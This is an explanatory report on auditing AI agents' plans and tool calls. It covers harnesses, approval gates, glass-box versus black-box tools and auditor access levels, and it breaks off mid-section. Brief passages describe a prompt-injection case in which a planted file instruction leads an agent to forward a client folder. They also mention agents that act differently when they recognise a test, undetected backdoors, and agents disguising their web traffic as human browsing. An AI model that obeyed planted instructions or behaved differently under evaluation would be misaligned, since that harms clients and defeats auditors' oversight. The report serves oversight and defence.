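# Inspecting the steps of AI agents: glass-box and black-box tools, and what auditors can verify

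## How an AI agent plans and acts

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. While a chatbot only replies with text, an agent can search a folder, change a file, send a message or pay a bill, then read the result and continue until the task is finished or it needs a person. In its policy post *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, says an agent works out for itself how to get what the user wants, while ordinary automation follows a fixed script.

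An AI agent can take actions, such as sending an email, before it gives its final answer, so people have reason to look at its steps as well as the answer. Glass-box tools show the steps in enough detail for a person to review and change them before they take effect, while black-box tools show only what went in and what came out. What either kind of tool can offer depends on how the agent produces a step as text and when that text leads to an action.

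### A document agent at a law firm

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describe a firm with a document agent. The case is invented: they built it for teaching and ran no agent. Take the firm to be a law firm. The agent may read one matter folder (the papers the firm keeps on a single case), summarise it and email documents. The job involves one outside counsel, a lawyer at another firm. Suppose a lawyer asks the agent to summarise the folder and send the summary to outside counsel. A plausible plan would be:

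1. List the files in the matter folder.
2. Read each file.
3. Write a two-page summary as a PDF.
4. Email the PDF to outside counsel.

Steps 1 to 3 change nothing outside the firm. Step 4 is irreversible, and the plan leaves out most of what matters about it, namely the exact address and the exact file.

### Model, harness, tools, environment

Anthropic divides an agent into four parts and illustrates them with an agent that files travel expenses. The model supplies the intelligence by reading and producing text. The harness holds the instructions and guardrails, such as rules to flag anything over $100 or never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or the expense software. Without them, it can read a receipt but cannot file it. The environment is where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach. Both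 the agent's access and the stakes therefore differ between a company laptop and a personal phone.

Writers draw the border of the harness in different places. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses the word more widely, for all the software scaffolding around a model, tools included. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, write an agent as a pair, model plus harness, and give the harness six jobs:

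- turning raw signals from outside into something the model can read
- choosing what goes into the model's context, the text it has in front of it at a given moment
- running the loop of steps
- turning the model's output into operations that a computer can execute
- storing plans, files and logs
- checking and restraining the run, for example through permission gates and audit traces

This report uses "harness" in the wider sense, which is more useful for inspecting an agent. The harness is the software around the model that sends it messages, runs its tool calls and usually writes the record of the run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same division, in which the model handles reasoning and the harness handles execution and logging. The software that carries out an agent's actions therefore usually writes the account of them too.

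### One tool call, from text to effect and back

A tool call is one request by the model to run a tool, with the values (arguments) that determine what the tool does. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation, states that the model never runs anything on its own. Step 4 of the lawyer's task would go roughly like this.

1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of the available tools. Each tool comes with a schema, a description of the arguments it takes. The email tool might take a recipient, a subject and an attachment.
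2. The model produces a structured request and stops. Going by the format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request has an identifier, the name of the tool and an object with the arguments: this address, this subject line, this PDF.
3. The harness reads the request and runs the tool. Here that means handing the message to the firm's mail server.
4. The harness writes down the result, "sent" or an error message, and labels it with the identifier of the request.
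5. The harness sends the model the whole conversation again with the result added. The model either makes another request or writes its final answer.

Before the third stage, the email exists only as a text description. As Guo and colleagues write, "a proposal is not an executed action". An approval gate belongs between the request and its execution, where it stops the process until a person or a rule accepts the next step.

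The model receives a tool's schema and result but not its code. If the email tool returns "sent" for a message that the mail server later drops, the model has no sign of the failure and will probably report success. One step of a plan can also produce several calls. For example, when a request lacks a required argument, the harness can return an error, and Claude will typically retry two or three times with corrections before stopping.

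### Deciding each step, or writing the plan first

The loop above does not specify how far ahead the model looks. In the older approach, it looks one step ahead. In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a language model alternates between a thought, an action and an observation. At step *t*, the model chooses an action a_t based on the context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), which contains every observation *o* and action *a* so far. *ReAct* introduced the idea of enlarging the set of possible actions from A, the moves that the environment allows, to A ∪ L, where L is language. An action from L is a thought, which does not affect the environment or return an observation and only adds to the context for the next choice.

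ReAct substantially improved agents' success rates at the time. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, its best trial succeeded on 71% of tasks, against 45% for the best trial with actions alone. On a simulated shopping site, the success rates were 40% with ReAct and 30% with actions alone. The models of 2022 have since been replaced, but *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) still called the ReAct pattern the predominant approach.

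Alternatively, an agent can first write a plan, which is a list, graph or program of steps, and then carry it out. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a planner, usually a strong model, that writes the whole plan, and an executor that works through it. The executor can be a smaller model or plain code. Some designs add a person or program, called a verifier, to inspect the plan before the executor starts.

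Only the plan-first design has a natural point for review before the agent acts. If the document agent uses ReAct and the lawyer checks on it while it is reading the ninth file, step 4 does not exist yet, so the lawyer cannot object to it. The lawyer could have the harness stop before every call, which does protect against a bad email, but would then have to judge each call without knowing what steps will follow. Anthropic found that when a task takes dozens of actions, repeated prompts cause friction and users sometimes stop paying attention to them. In *Osprey*, Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025) criticize step-by-step agents for offering "few natural points for human oversight" before costly or irreversible actions. Their own agent framework is in use at a particle accelerator in Berkeley, where a wrong command reaches real equipment. Its agent writes the complete plan before it calls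 any tool, and operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps.

Commercial products call this arrangement Plan Mode. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of such a mode for spreadsheets, describes the usual sequence. The agent asks clarifying questions, presents a plan, and leaves Plan Mode to start work once the user agrees. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, the user can edit the plan before approving it and can interrupt the agent afterwards. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gives another reason to separate planning from execution: a user who sees the whole plan at the start can form an overall picture of what the agent will do.

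Planning first also helps against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. If a document in the matter folder contained an instruction to forward the folder to a stranger, a ReAct agent might obey it. An agent that finished its plan before opening any file would have no step for forwarding. However, Del Rosario and colleagues point out that the planted text can still end up in the summary. The protection presumably weakens if the agent reads the files to write the plan.

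A plan fixed in advance is rigid. If half the folder turns out to be scans that the agent cannot read, the four-step plan is wrong, but a strict executor will follow it anyway unless the design allows for a new plan. Many systems therefore combine the two patterns, with a plan at the top and a small ReAct agent carrying out each step. This is sensible, but it means the reviewer has approved less of what the agent will do. For example, the reviewer may approve the step "Email the PDF to outside counsel" before the agent has chosen the address.

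### Before, during and after the run

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods of auditing agents, sorts evidence by when it becomes available. Before a run, an inspector has only the plan and the configuration, meaning the agent's tools and permissions, and can ask whether these go beyond what the task needs. During a run, the inspector has a growing record of steps but no outcome yet, and has to predict trouble without raising too many false alarms. Afterwards, the inspector has the whole run record, the log of the agent's work, and can ask whether the run failed, at which step, and from what kind of fault.

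The *CatchBench* scores give a rough idea of how hard each job is for automated methods. On 1,187 configurations, the best method for spotting excess permissions reached an F1 of 0.695 (a score from 0 to 1 that both misses and false alarms lower), not much better than the 0.601 from flagging every permission as excessive. Runs in progress and finished runs are scored by ROC-AUC, where guessing gets about 0.5. For software-repair tasks, the best method averaged 0.818 from partial records and 0.850 from complete ones. For simulated customer-service tasks, the figures were 0.645 and 0.665. On these two collections, at least, the type of task affected the scores more than whether the run had ended.

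What an inspector can do about a problem depends heavily on when they find it. Before the run, they can delete a step from the plan. During the run, they can stop the agent if they act quickly enough. Afterwards, they can only establish what happened, and no later investigation can recreate evidence that nobody captured (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Auditable Agents*). Inspection before the run does not replace inspection afterwards. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only a run record shows what it did.

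In practice, people oversee agents mainly before and after a task, which is unsurprising because the point of delegating a task is not having to watch it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found four kinds of oversight among developers who use software agents: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring it live, and reviewing the work afterwards. *Waypoint* (2026), which proposes a way for developers to authorise plans, cites interviews in which experienced developers rarely monitored agents live.

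The people who inspect an agent also differ in what they can access. The user, here the lawyer, knows what the task was for and sees whatever the screen shows, mostly before and during the run. The operator, here the firm and its IT staff, deploys the agent, chooses its tools, sets its permissions and holds the logs, so it can inspect before, during and after the run. An outside auditor, perhaps working for a client of the firm, usually arrives after the run and depends on records that others kept and agree to hand over. Nian and colleagues therefore distinguish auditing, which means reconstructing what happened, from auditability, which the system must have beforehand. An auditable system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an audit to succeed.

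### Visible, editable, reviewable, verifiable

Four terms describe an agent's steps more precisely than the catch-all "transparent". A step is visible if a person can see that the agent took it or intends to take it. It is editable if a person can change it and the agent then works from the changed version. It is reviewable if a person can see the details that determine its effect before it takes effect, and the harness waits for that person's decision. It is verifiable if someone who was not there can later check, from records, what the step did and whether it followed a stated rule.

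Users can sometimes see an agent's step but not change it. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the developer's application usually receives the search and its results together after the search has finished. If the document agent searched the web for a client's name, the lawyer could read the exact query on the screen but could not change or stop it.

Users who can edit an agent's plan may still be unable to check the actions it takes. In a study by He and colleagues, 248 people used an agent for simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. In one of the four conditions, participants could add, delete, rewrite and split the steps of the plan, which the agent then executed automatically. The agent turned each step into a tool call with specific arguments only during execution, so these participants could change the wording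 of the payment step but had no chance to check the payment itself.

If the lawyer sees the finished email, with its address and attachment, and clicks to approve it, the step is reviewable. But if the log stores only the time and the fact that the email tool ran, an auditor six months later cannot tell who received what, so the step is not verifiable. Nian and colleagues give the parallel case of a log that records a database query without its arguments or the data it returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action.

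Having one of the four properties does not guarantee having the others. A server-run web search can be verifiable, given a good log, even though nobody had the chance to review it. A log with every field filled in may still not be enough for verification, because, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out, whether anyone can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. If the only log of the lawyer's email came from the firm's own harness, the auditor has nothing to compare that log with.

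## What makes a tool glass-box or black-box

The term "black box" is much older than AI agents. In software testing, a black-box test feeds inputs to a program and checks the outputs, while a white-box test, sometimes called a "glass-box" test, also uses the source code. Machine learning researchers later used "glass box" for models simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree, where a person can follow every branch from the input to the answer.

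Nobody can read a large language model that way, so for agents "glass-box" describes only the steps. The model that chooses them may be as opaque as any other. The term is easy to confuse with "white-box access", which is auditors' term for access to the model itself.

### What auditors mean by access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took their terms from security and software testing and added two of their own, de facto white-box access and outside-the-box access:

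- Black-box access lets an auditor choose inputs and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities from which the model picks its next word.
- De facto white-box access lets an auditor run any process on the model indirectly, without being able to copy its parameters.
- White-box access opens everything in the model: its weights, its activations (the internal values it computes while running) and the ability to train it further.
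- Outside-the-box access covers information about how developers built and deployed the system, including source code, training data and internal test results.

They argue against relying on black-box access because a model has far too many possible inputs to try them all. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and can miss failures such as backdoors. Auditors also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, for example, the auditor may not know whether the model or a filter in front of it refused.

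*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because it yields evidence about the actual system, works regardless of the system's internals, and is easy to repeat. These are good reasons, but the evidence is weaker for agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent that passed an audit may behave differently after an update or a change of tools, and may change its behavior when it recognizes a test. Querying an agent in advance is therefore a weak substitute for seeing what it did in actual use.

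More recent work on auditor access keeps the same scale for the model but also considers information and time. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels for outside evaluators. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They treat time separately. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

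Their scheme counts the raw chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers, as black-box access. It lists the architecture of the agent's scaffolding, meaning how it builds prompts and runs its loop, under information rather than model access, at the fullest level of disclosure. An auditor could therefore read every step the document agent took, and all its written reasoning, and still have only black-box access to the model.

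### An open harness around a closed model

An agent's plans, tool calls, arguments and results all pass through the harness as text or structured data, which the harness can display, hold back or alter. The model chooses its steps through a computation over billions of numbers, and the harness receives only the outcome.

Run records and access to the model are useful for different questions. With a good run record, an auditor can check whether the firm's agent emailed a summary to the wrong lawyer without examining the model, which a research team with the full weights but no record couldn't do. The record of one run is little help in predicting whether the agent would make the same mistake with a differently worded request. For that, testing the model or studying its internals is more useful.

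The survey *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) divides transparency along similar lines. Interpretability is insight into a model's internal mechanisms, explainability is the ability to give users reasons they can understand, and auditability is support for checking what happened and who is accountable. A glass-box agent mainly helps with auditability. It may also display reasons, but whether an agent's written reasoning explains its actions is a separate problem.

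### Five questions to ask of a tool

A product can show one part of a run and hide another, so the label "glass-box" or "black-box" alone is not very informative. Five questions are more useful for classifying tools.

1. Does the tool show its plan before the first outside effect? An outside effect is anything that reaches beyond the session, such as a sent message, a changed shared file or a payment. If the document agent lists its steps after the email has gone, the lawyer has a report and no longer has a choice.
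2. Does it show the real arguments, or a summary? "Email the PDF to outside counsel" is a summary. The lawyer can spot a wrong address only if the address is on the screen.
3. Does an edit change what runs? Some tools execute the edited version directly. Others pass the edit to the model as one more instruction, which the model may follow imperfectly.
4. Does the display match what the environment registered? A display of "sent" does not prove that the email arrived. To find out, someone has to look at the mail server's own account.
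5. Can an outsider obtain the record? The client's auditor may never have had a login to the firm's system.

A tool is a glass box for its user if it shows its plan and real arguments in time for the user to edit them, and then runs the edited version. Whether anyone can check the run later is a separate question. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) distinguishes how much an auditor sees from whether anyone could have fabricated it. Full white-box access to files that the audited company could have altered scores only 1 on the paper's evidence scale of 0 to 3.

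### Three current products

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes closest to a glass box when the user turns on its plan mode. The model explores the project by reading files and running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), then writes a plan. Claude Code blocks edits to the source code until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. The user can rewrite the plan in a text editor.

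How much the user sees after that depends on how they approve. They can review each edit individually, which shows them the actual change, or start the work in auto mode, where a second model called a classifier checks actions before they run and blocks those that look dangerous. Where auto mode is available, the classifier by default also checks the exploratory commands that run before there is a plan. A command with an outside effect could in principle get through at that stage.

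Users also have to ask for plan mode or set it as their default. By November 2026, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code started in auto mode, so a user who kept the default settings would not ordinarily see a plan to approve.

Research tools have moved toward editable plans. ChatGPT's deep research mode, which searches many sources and writes a report, got one in February 2026, according to release notes quoted by MacRumors (2026). Users can edit the plan before the research starts, watch its progress, interrupt it to change the focus, and update which sources it may use, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. In the Gemini app, users can click "Edit plan" before clicking "Start research", according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*.

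These plans lay out a line of research, but the agent has to choose many of its search queries as it goes, partly because of what it has just read, so the user cannot approve them all in advance. This hardly matters for a report on the history of computer chips, but it matters more to a law firm, where a query might contain a client's name.

The same kind of agent can be almost a black box when a developer calls it from another program. According to Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, plan review and summaries of the agent's reasoning are both off by default there, and a developer who leaves them off may receive only the final report. With plan review on, the agent returns a plan, the developer replies with a request such as "less history, more comparison", and the agent returns a new plan. The developer doesn't edit the plan directly, so they have to read the new version to see whether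 the request had any effect. They then start the research by sending a message with plan review switched off.

Browser agents click and type on web pages for the user. In Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, the older side panel shows the user a plan that lists the websites Claude will use and the approach it will take. The user can approve the plan, or reject it and ask for another. The newer panel makes no plan, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. In its manual mode, it asks before each action, and the user can allow that action, allow everything on that website, or refuse. In its default mode, Claude checks its own actions for safety and stops to ask only when it needs to.

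In August 2026, Anthropic was still rolling out the newer panel to Pro subscribers. By November, only Enterprise customers who had not yet enabled it still had the older one. During those months, permanent deletions, such as emptying the trash, also went from being prohibited for Claude to requiring explicit permission. Judged by the first three questions, this browser agent became less of a glass box during 2026, at least for people who keep the default. Its manual mode does present individual actions to the user, but without a plan that puts them in context.

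All three kinds of product give users some way to check the display against the outside world. A programmer can run `git diff`, a command that lists the changes in a project's files regardless of what the agent reported, but it will not show a message that a shell command sent over the network. The reader of a research report can open the cited pages but cannot tell from them what the agent read and left out. Someone using a browser agent can look at the web page itself.

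An outsider generally has to get records from the user or the user's employer, and the product itself generates those records. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation also deletes its research outputs. Gemini users can find past reports only if they keep their activity setting on. OpenAI directs organizations' administrators to an interface for retrieving conversations. Claude in Chrome offers a useful permission history, but knowing that a user allowed actions on a website isn't enough to establish what the agent did there.

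### What the 2025 AI Agent Index found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of such products. The researchers selected 30 prominent agents from 95 candidates: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows. For each agent, they filled in 45 fields from public sources such as documentation, websites and demos, with a cut-off of December 31, 2025. They did not test how the agents behaved. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, and only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments.

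Ten of the 30 agents provided detailed traces of their actions and showed their reasoning. Six showed summarized reasoning without detailed traces of tool use. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a rate limit. This last count measures something different from the first two, because usage monitoring can mean little more than knowing how much of an allowance is left. For many business platforms, the public documents also left it unclear whether anyone could monitor an individual run. It is safest to conclude only that about a third of these agents had a publicly documented, detailed trace at the end of 2025. Some of the others may have had one that their makers did not document.

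A trace also does not let the user intervene. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the agents, but none for four that ran autonomously. Two of the five browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and the one from Browser Use, gave users no way to take part once a task had begun.

The index also has some bearing on whether the environment's records can serve as a check. Of the 30 agents, only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from. Six agents made their traffic look like that of a person using Chrome, so a website's log would record their clicks accurately but be misleading about who made them.

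These figures are now almost a year old. In July 2026 the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page still showed the December 2025 snapshot, the latest edition. Some of the products have since changed. Staufer and colleagues reported that coding and command-line agents required explicit confirmation for file edits and commands, but Claude Code, which is in the index, now starts with a classifier doing most of that review. ChatGPT's editable research plan also came out after the cut-off. The counts describe the market at the end of 2025 and are not reliable evidence of how any particular product works today.

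### Opaque tools inside a glass-box agent

An agent can show all its own steps and still pass part of the work to a tool that doesn't show its steps. Suppose the document agent sends a legal question to Google's research agent, and the firm's developers have kept the default settings. The lawyer sees a single tool call, with a question going in and a report coming back some minutes later. The research agent may have run dozens of searches in between, and because the lawyer can't see them, that part of the work is a black box.

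Twenty of the 30 agents in the index supported the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Six, all business platforms, supported a protocol that lets agents work with other agents. Staufer and colleagues note that all the companies whose products they examined in depth had limited control over interactions with external tools. HubSpot, for example, cannot anticipate every use of the agents that businesses build with its Breeze platform, and those businesses cannot inspect the underlying model.

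The lawyer can still inspect what goes into the research agent and what comes out. They can remove the client's name from the question before it is sent, and read the report before their own agent relies on it. But they can't establish what the research agent did with the question, including whether it passed it to another service. The risk depends on what the closed part can do. A closed calculator poses little risk, but a closed sub-agent with its own email account could cause an outside effect that appears nowhere in the plan the lawyer approved.

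Better logs would help, but they are hard to build across companies. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the chain of delegation as it stood at each call, which would show who had passed the task to whom. It also concludes that logs from which several organizations could reconstruct a run need further specification. Raza and colleagues also find gaps in how current methods cover the origins of tool results and coordination between agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that agents may behave differently in combination than they do alone, so an auditor cannot rely on testing each part separately.

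### Too many steps to read

One objection to glass-box tools is that people will not read what they show. Yocco's *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)*, a guide for interface designers, says that a black box leaves users feeling powerless, while a "data dump" of every log line teaches them to ignore the stream until something breaks, when they lack the context to fix it. Frequent approval requests cause a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, they prevent users from starting a large task and walking away, and some developers turn the permission checks off entirely. A tool that asks for approval of every action can therefore end up with less oversight than one that asks about only a few.

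The usual reply is to show detail in layers. Yocco sorts an agent's decisions by how much is at stake and whether the user can undo them. Renaming a file needs only a log entry, while deleting a server needs a pause, an explanation and the user's explicit permission. In one of Yocco's cases, an insurer's claims agent generated more than 50 log events per claim, and the designers reduced them to three status messages about the photos, the police report and the policy.

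Claude Code also shows its steps at different levels of detail. On the forum Hacker News, a user wrote that seeing which files Claude was reading had often shown them how to interrupt and supply more context. A member of the product's team who posts as bcherny replied that full file paths now appear in a "verbose" view, and that a keyboard shortcut shows further detail. Claude Code hides the model's reasoning unless the user asks for summaries because, as bcherny put it, "most people don't look at it". According to Futurism's *Black Box AI*, some developers at workshops in London were uneasy about no longer seeing the reasoning.

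Layering is probably the right answer, but it works only if the real details are underneath. Yocco reports, without giving figures, that the insurer's new messages restored users' confidence, but that doesn't show that users could catch the agent's errors. One message read "Comparing against 500 vehicle impact profiles". The designers had written it in advance for that stage of the process, so it would presumably have looked the same if the agent had been comparing the wrong photos. Unless the user can open the message and see which photos the agent used, the tool is still a black box despite the new messages.

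The designers also have to judge correctly which steps are serious. Yocco's table lists "Sending a draft to a client" among the reversible actions, for which a notification and a review trail are enough, but a law firm cannot unsend a draft. A better design for the document agent would collapse the reading of forty files into one line that the lawyer can expand, and show the recipient and attachment of every outgoing email in full before it is sent.

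## How plans are written so that people can read and edit them

How much a person can check before an agent runs depends on the form of the plan as well as the tool that displays it. A lawyer who approves the step "Email the PDF to outside counsel" may never see an address, because the sentence makes sense without one. Agents' plans come in four main forms: a numbered list in ordinary language, a graph of dependent tasks, a program, and a formal planning language. Roughly in that order, they become harder for most people to read and easier for a machine to check.

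### Numbered lists

The document agent's original plan was a list of four steps: list the files, read each file, write a two-page summary as a PDF, and email it to outside counsel. Anyone can read and edit such a list, and *Magentic-UI* (2025) uses plain-language steps for its agent's plans. After an edit, the model still has to interpret the new wording. Software can check very little about a plan written this way, perhaps only that no step contains a forbidden word.

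The list omits the address, leaves unclear whether "each file" includes old drafts, and doesn't mark which steps rest on a guess. In the interviews for *Waypoint*, one software practitioner described a plan that overlooked a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. The restriction made part of the plan impossible. *Waypoint* keeps the plan in ordinary language but adds separate places for assumptions, which the developer can challenge, and for acceptance criteria, the conditions the finished work must meet.

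### Graphs of dependent tasks

In a graph, each task is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another when the second uses something the first produced. The arrows never form a loop, so no task ends up waiting for itself. The technical name is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Here is the document agent's plan with one row per node:

| Node | Task | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | List the files | matter folder | file list |
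| B | Read each file | file list (from A) | notes |
| C | Write a two-page summary | notes (from B) | summary PDF |
| D | Look up outside counsel's address | matter folder | address |
| E | Email the summary | summary PDF (from C), address (from D) | mail server's reply |

Node D wasn't in the list. The email needs an address, so the graph has to show where the address comes from, and the lawyer can ask whether the matter folder is a good place to get it.

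If someone deletes node C, node E has nothing to attach, and software can detect that without understanding law or email. Software can also check for loops and for inputs that no node produces. The planner in *Agentic DAG-Orchestrated Planner Framework for Multi-Modal, Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) also checks its graph against the layout of the data before running it. The wording inside each node is still as imprecise as in the list.

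L.A.K.E., a system for answering questions from company data, also draws its plans as graphs. *L.A.K.E* (Bussotti, Otani and Kandogan, 2026) compares three planners. The iterative planner works one step at a time, much like ReAct. The single-shot planner writes the whole plan at once. The cascade planner first describes the steps in ordinary language, and a second component turns each description into an exact tool call. With the single-shot and cascade planners, a person can review the graph before the run, although the cascade planner can also start early steps while still preparing later ones.

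Each planner ran five times on 66 questions written by a language model, and another model picked out the correct results. With models of the same class, the best single-shot planner got 18.5 picks and averaged 75 seconds, while the iterative planner got 19.5 picks and averaged 204 seconds. A single-shot planner with a stronger reasoning model got 41.5 picks in about 73 seconds. A model's picks are a rough measure of quality, but on these questions, at least, using a plan that people could review in advance saved a lot of time and lowered quality only slightly.

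In L.A.K.E.'s interface, a user can click a node in the graph to see the exact database query and what it returned. The graph also shows which result went into which tool. This is often enough to find a mistake, but it doesn't show why the planner chose that tool. *Making Agent Planning Transparent*, a summary by the system's developer, Megagon Labs, therefore goes a bit far in presenting the interface as a way to understand why an agent acted as it did. Users can't edit the graph yet, but Bussotti and colleagues list this as future work.

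### Programs that consult the model

A plan can also be a program. This version of the document agent's plan is in simplified Python:

```python
files = list_files(matter)
notes = [read_file(f) for f in files]
summary = ask_model("Summarise these notes in two pages.", notes)
answer = ask_model("Does this reveal our strategy? Yes or No.", summary)
if answer != "No":
    stop("A lawyer needs to read this summary.")
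pdf = make_pdf(summary)
address = matter.outside_counsel_email
if not lawyer_approves(pdf, address):
    stop("No approval.")
send_email(to=address, attachment=pdf)
```

The program calls the model on the two lines with `ask_model`, and ordinary code determines everything else. If the model returns anything except "No", the program stops. Whatever the model writes, the program can't reach the last line without the lawyer's approval.

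When someone edits a program, the edited version is exactly what runs. A machine can check the syntax and run tests, for example by replacing the model's answer with "Yes" and confirming that no email goes out. But the program doesn't specify what the model will write in the summary or how well it will judge whether the text reveals strategy, and many lawyers can't read Python.

In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should not control loops and branches, because each choice it makes could be wrong and the risk grows over a long task. If a model chooses correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets through 50 choices without a mistake only about 60% of the time. A model asked to fetch and summarise eight web pages might fetch the first one twice and skip the fifth, while a three-line loop would visit each page once. They overstate the case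 a little, since agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but they are right that a better model only makes these errors rarer.

The best evidence for this design comes from Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*. On 1,000 travel-planning tasks, their program with a model inside it met every requirement 35.6% of the time, compared with 18% for the best competing agent. The program broke common-sense rules 11 times and the competitor 275 times, for example by visiting the same restaurant twice. To test whether the program did better only because it had more knowledge of the rules, they put the same rules into the other agents' prompts and ran 100 of the tasks. On a separate score for meeting constraints, the best of those agents got 24.5 and the program got 37.2, so knowing the rules doesn't fully explain the program's lead.

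However, the program broke more of the requirements that users had stated, such as a budget limit (336 violations against 265). It enforces only the rules written into it, and Qiu and colleagues had concentrated on the common-sense ones. They say that more checks in the code would close the gap.

Like any plan fixed in advance, these plans are inflexible. The program above can't handle a folder of scans unless its author planned for them. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes fixed workflow templates as expensive to build and brittle when the systems around them change. In simulated science experiments, Qiu and colleagues found that some tasks, including growing plants, required discoveries that no fixed procedure could anticipate. Both their program and a ReAct agent failed at these tasks. Qiu and colleagues recommend general-purpose agents for open-ended problems, and Qi and colleagues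 also accept that exploratory research may suit a model that directs itself.

Writing a plan may not take much work. Three of the programs by Qiu and colleagues had between 87 and 332 lines. Of 53 workflows that people wrote with an AI assistant's help, more than 90% passed their checks within five rounds of dialogue. Alternatively, a company can let an agent explore first, then turn recurring patterns into fixed workflows. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) reports that doing this at one organization cut costs by more than 70% while the volume of work doubled, but predicts less benefit where most cases are new. At a law firm, this approach would presumably suit routine filings better than unusual disputes.

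### Preconditions and effects

The most exact form is a formal planning language, and the standard one is PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), which developed from an older system called STRIPS. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify agents' behavior, a PDDL description has two parts, a domain and a problem. The domain lists the possible actions, each with preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and effects, the facts it adds or deletes. The problem lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the goal.

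The email action for the document agent could look like this:

```
(:action send
  :parameters (?d - document ?p - person)
  :precondition (and (written ?d) (approved ?d ?p))
  :effect (and (sent ?d ?p) (not (approved ?d ?p))))
```

The agent may send document *d* to person *p* only if the document exists and someone has approved sending it to that person. Sending it uses up the approval, so a second email would need a new one. With similar definitions for the other actions, the whole plan is four lines:

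```
(list-files matter)
(read-files matter)
(write-summary matter summary)
(send summary counsel)
```

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes a checker for such plans that reads each action's syntax, tests the action's preconditions against the current state, and tests whether the goal holds at the end. A person can do the same by hand. Suppose the only fact at the start is that the agent may read the matter folder, and the goal is `(sent summary counsel)`.

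| Action | Facts it needs | Do they hold? | Facts it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list-files` | may read folder | yes | files listed |
| `read-files` | files listed | yes | files read |
| `write-summary` | files read | yes | summary written |
| `send` | summary written, summary approved for counsel | no, approval missing | none |

After three steps, the state contains four facts: the agent may read the folder, has listed the files, has read them and has written the summary. The fourth step, `send`, requires an approval, so it is invalid and the plan fails. Adding `(approve summary counsel)` before the last line repairs the plan, because the summary has been written by then and the action adds the missing approval. `send` can then run, deleting the approval and adding the goal, `(sent summary counsel)`. If someone moved the approval to the top of the plan, the check would fail again because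 there would be no summary to approve.

An edit to the plan affects one run, and the checker can test the edit immediately. Editing the domain, for example by removing the approval from the preconditions of `send`, changes the rule for every plan.

A valid plan can still be a bad one. The checker cannot determine whether the summary is accurate or which email address belongs to the object named `counsel`. It also accepts `approve` as a step, although only the lawyer can perform it, so a valid plan shows where approval should happen, not whether anyone gave it. Making the agent wait for that approval requires a system that enforces the plan during the run.

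The formal description may also leave something out. *PDDLCoder* (2026) gives the example of moving rings between pegs, where models often produce plans that move a ring from underneath another one. To catch such errors, it has a second model compare the plan with the original description in ordinary language, without seeing the formal version. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark on which most of the PDDL that models wrote had correct syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of it had the right meaning. Newer models may well do better, but a checker can't detect mistakes in meaning, because it assumes the description is correct.

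### Editing a plan in AMBIPOM

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a research prototype that lets people edit a graph by hand or through a model. It is built for systems in which a planner distributes tasks among specialized agents. The prototype has one agent each for code, mathematics, web search and common-sense questions. The screen shows a chat on one side and the graph on the other.

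The planner is a language model. It writes the first plan, P₀, from the user's question Q and the descriptions A of the available agents:

P₀ = planner(Q, A)

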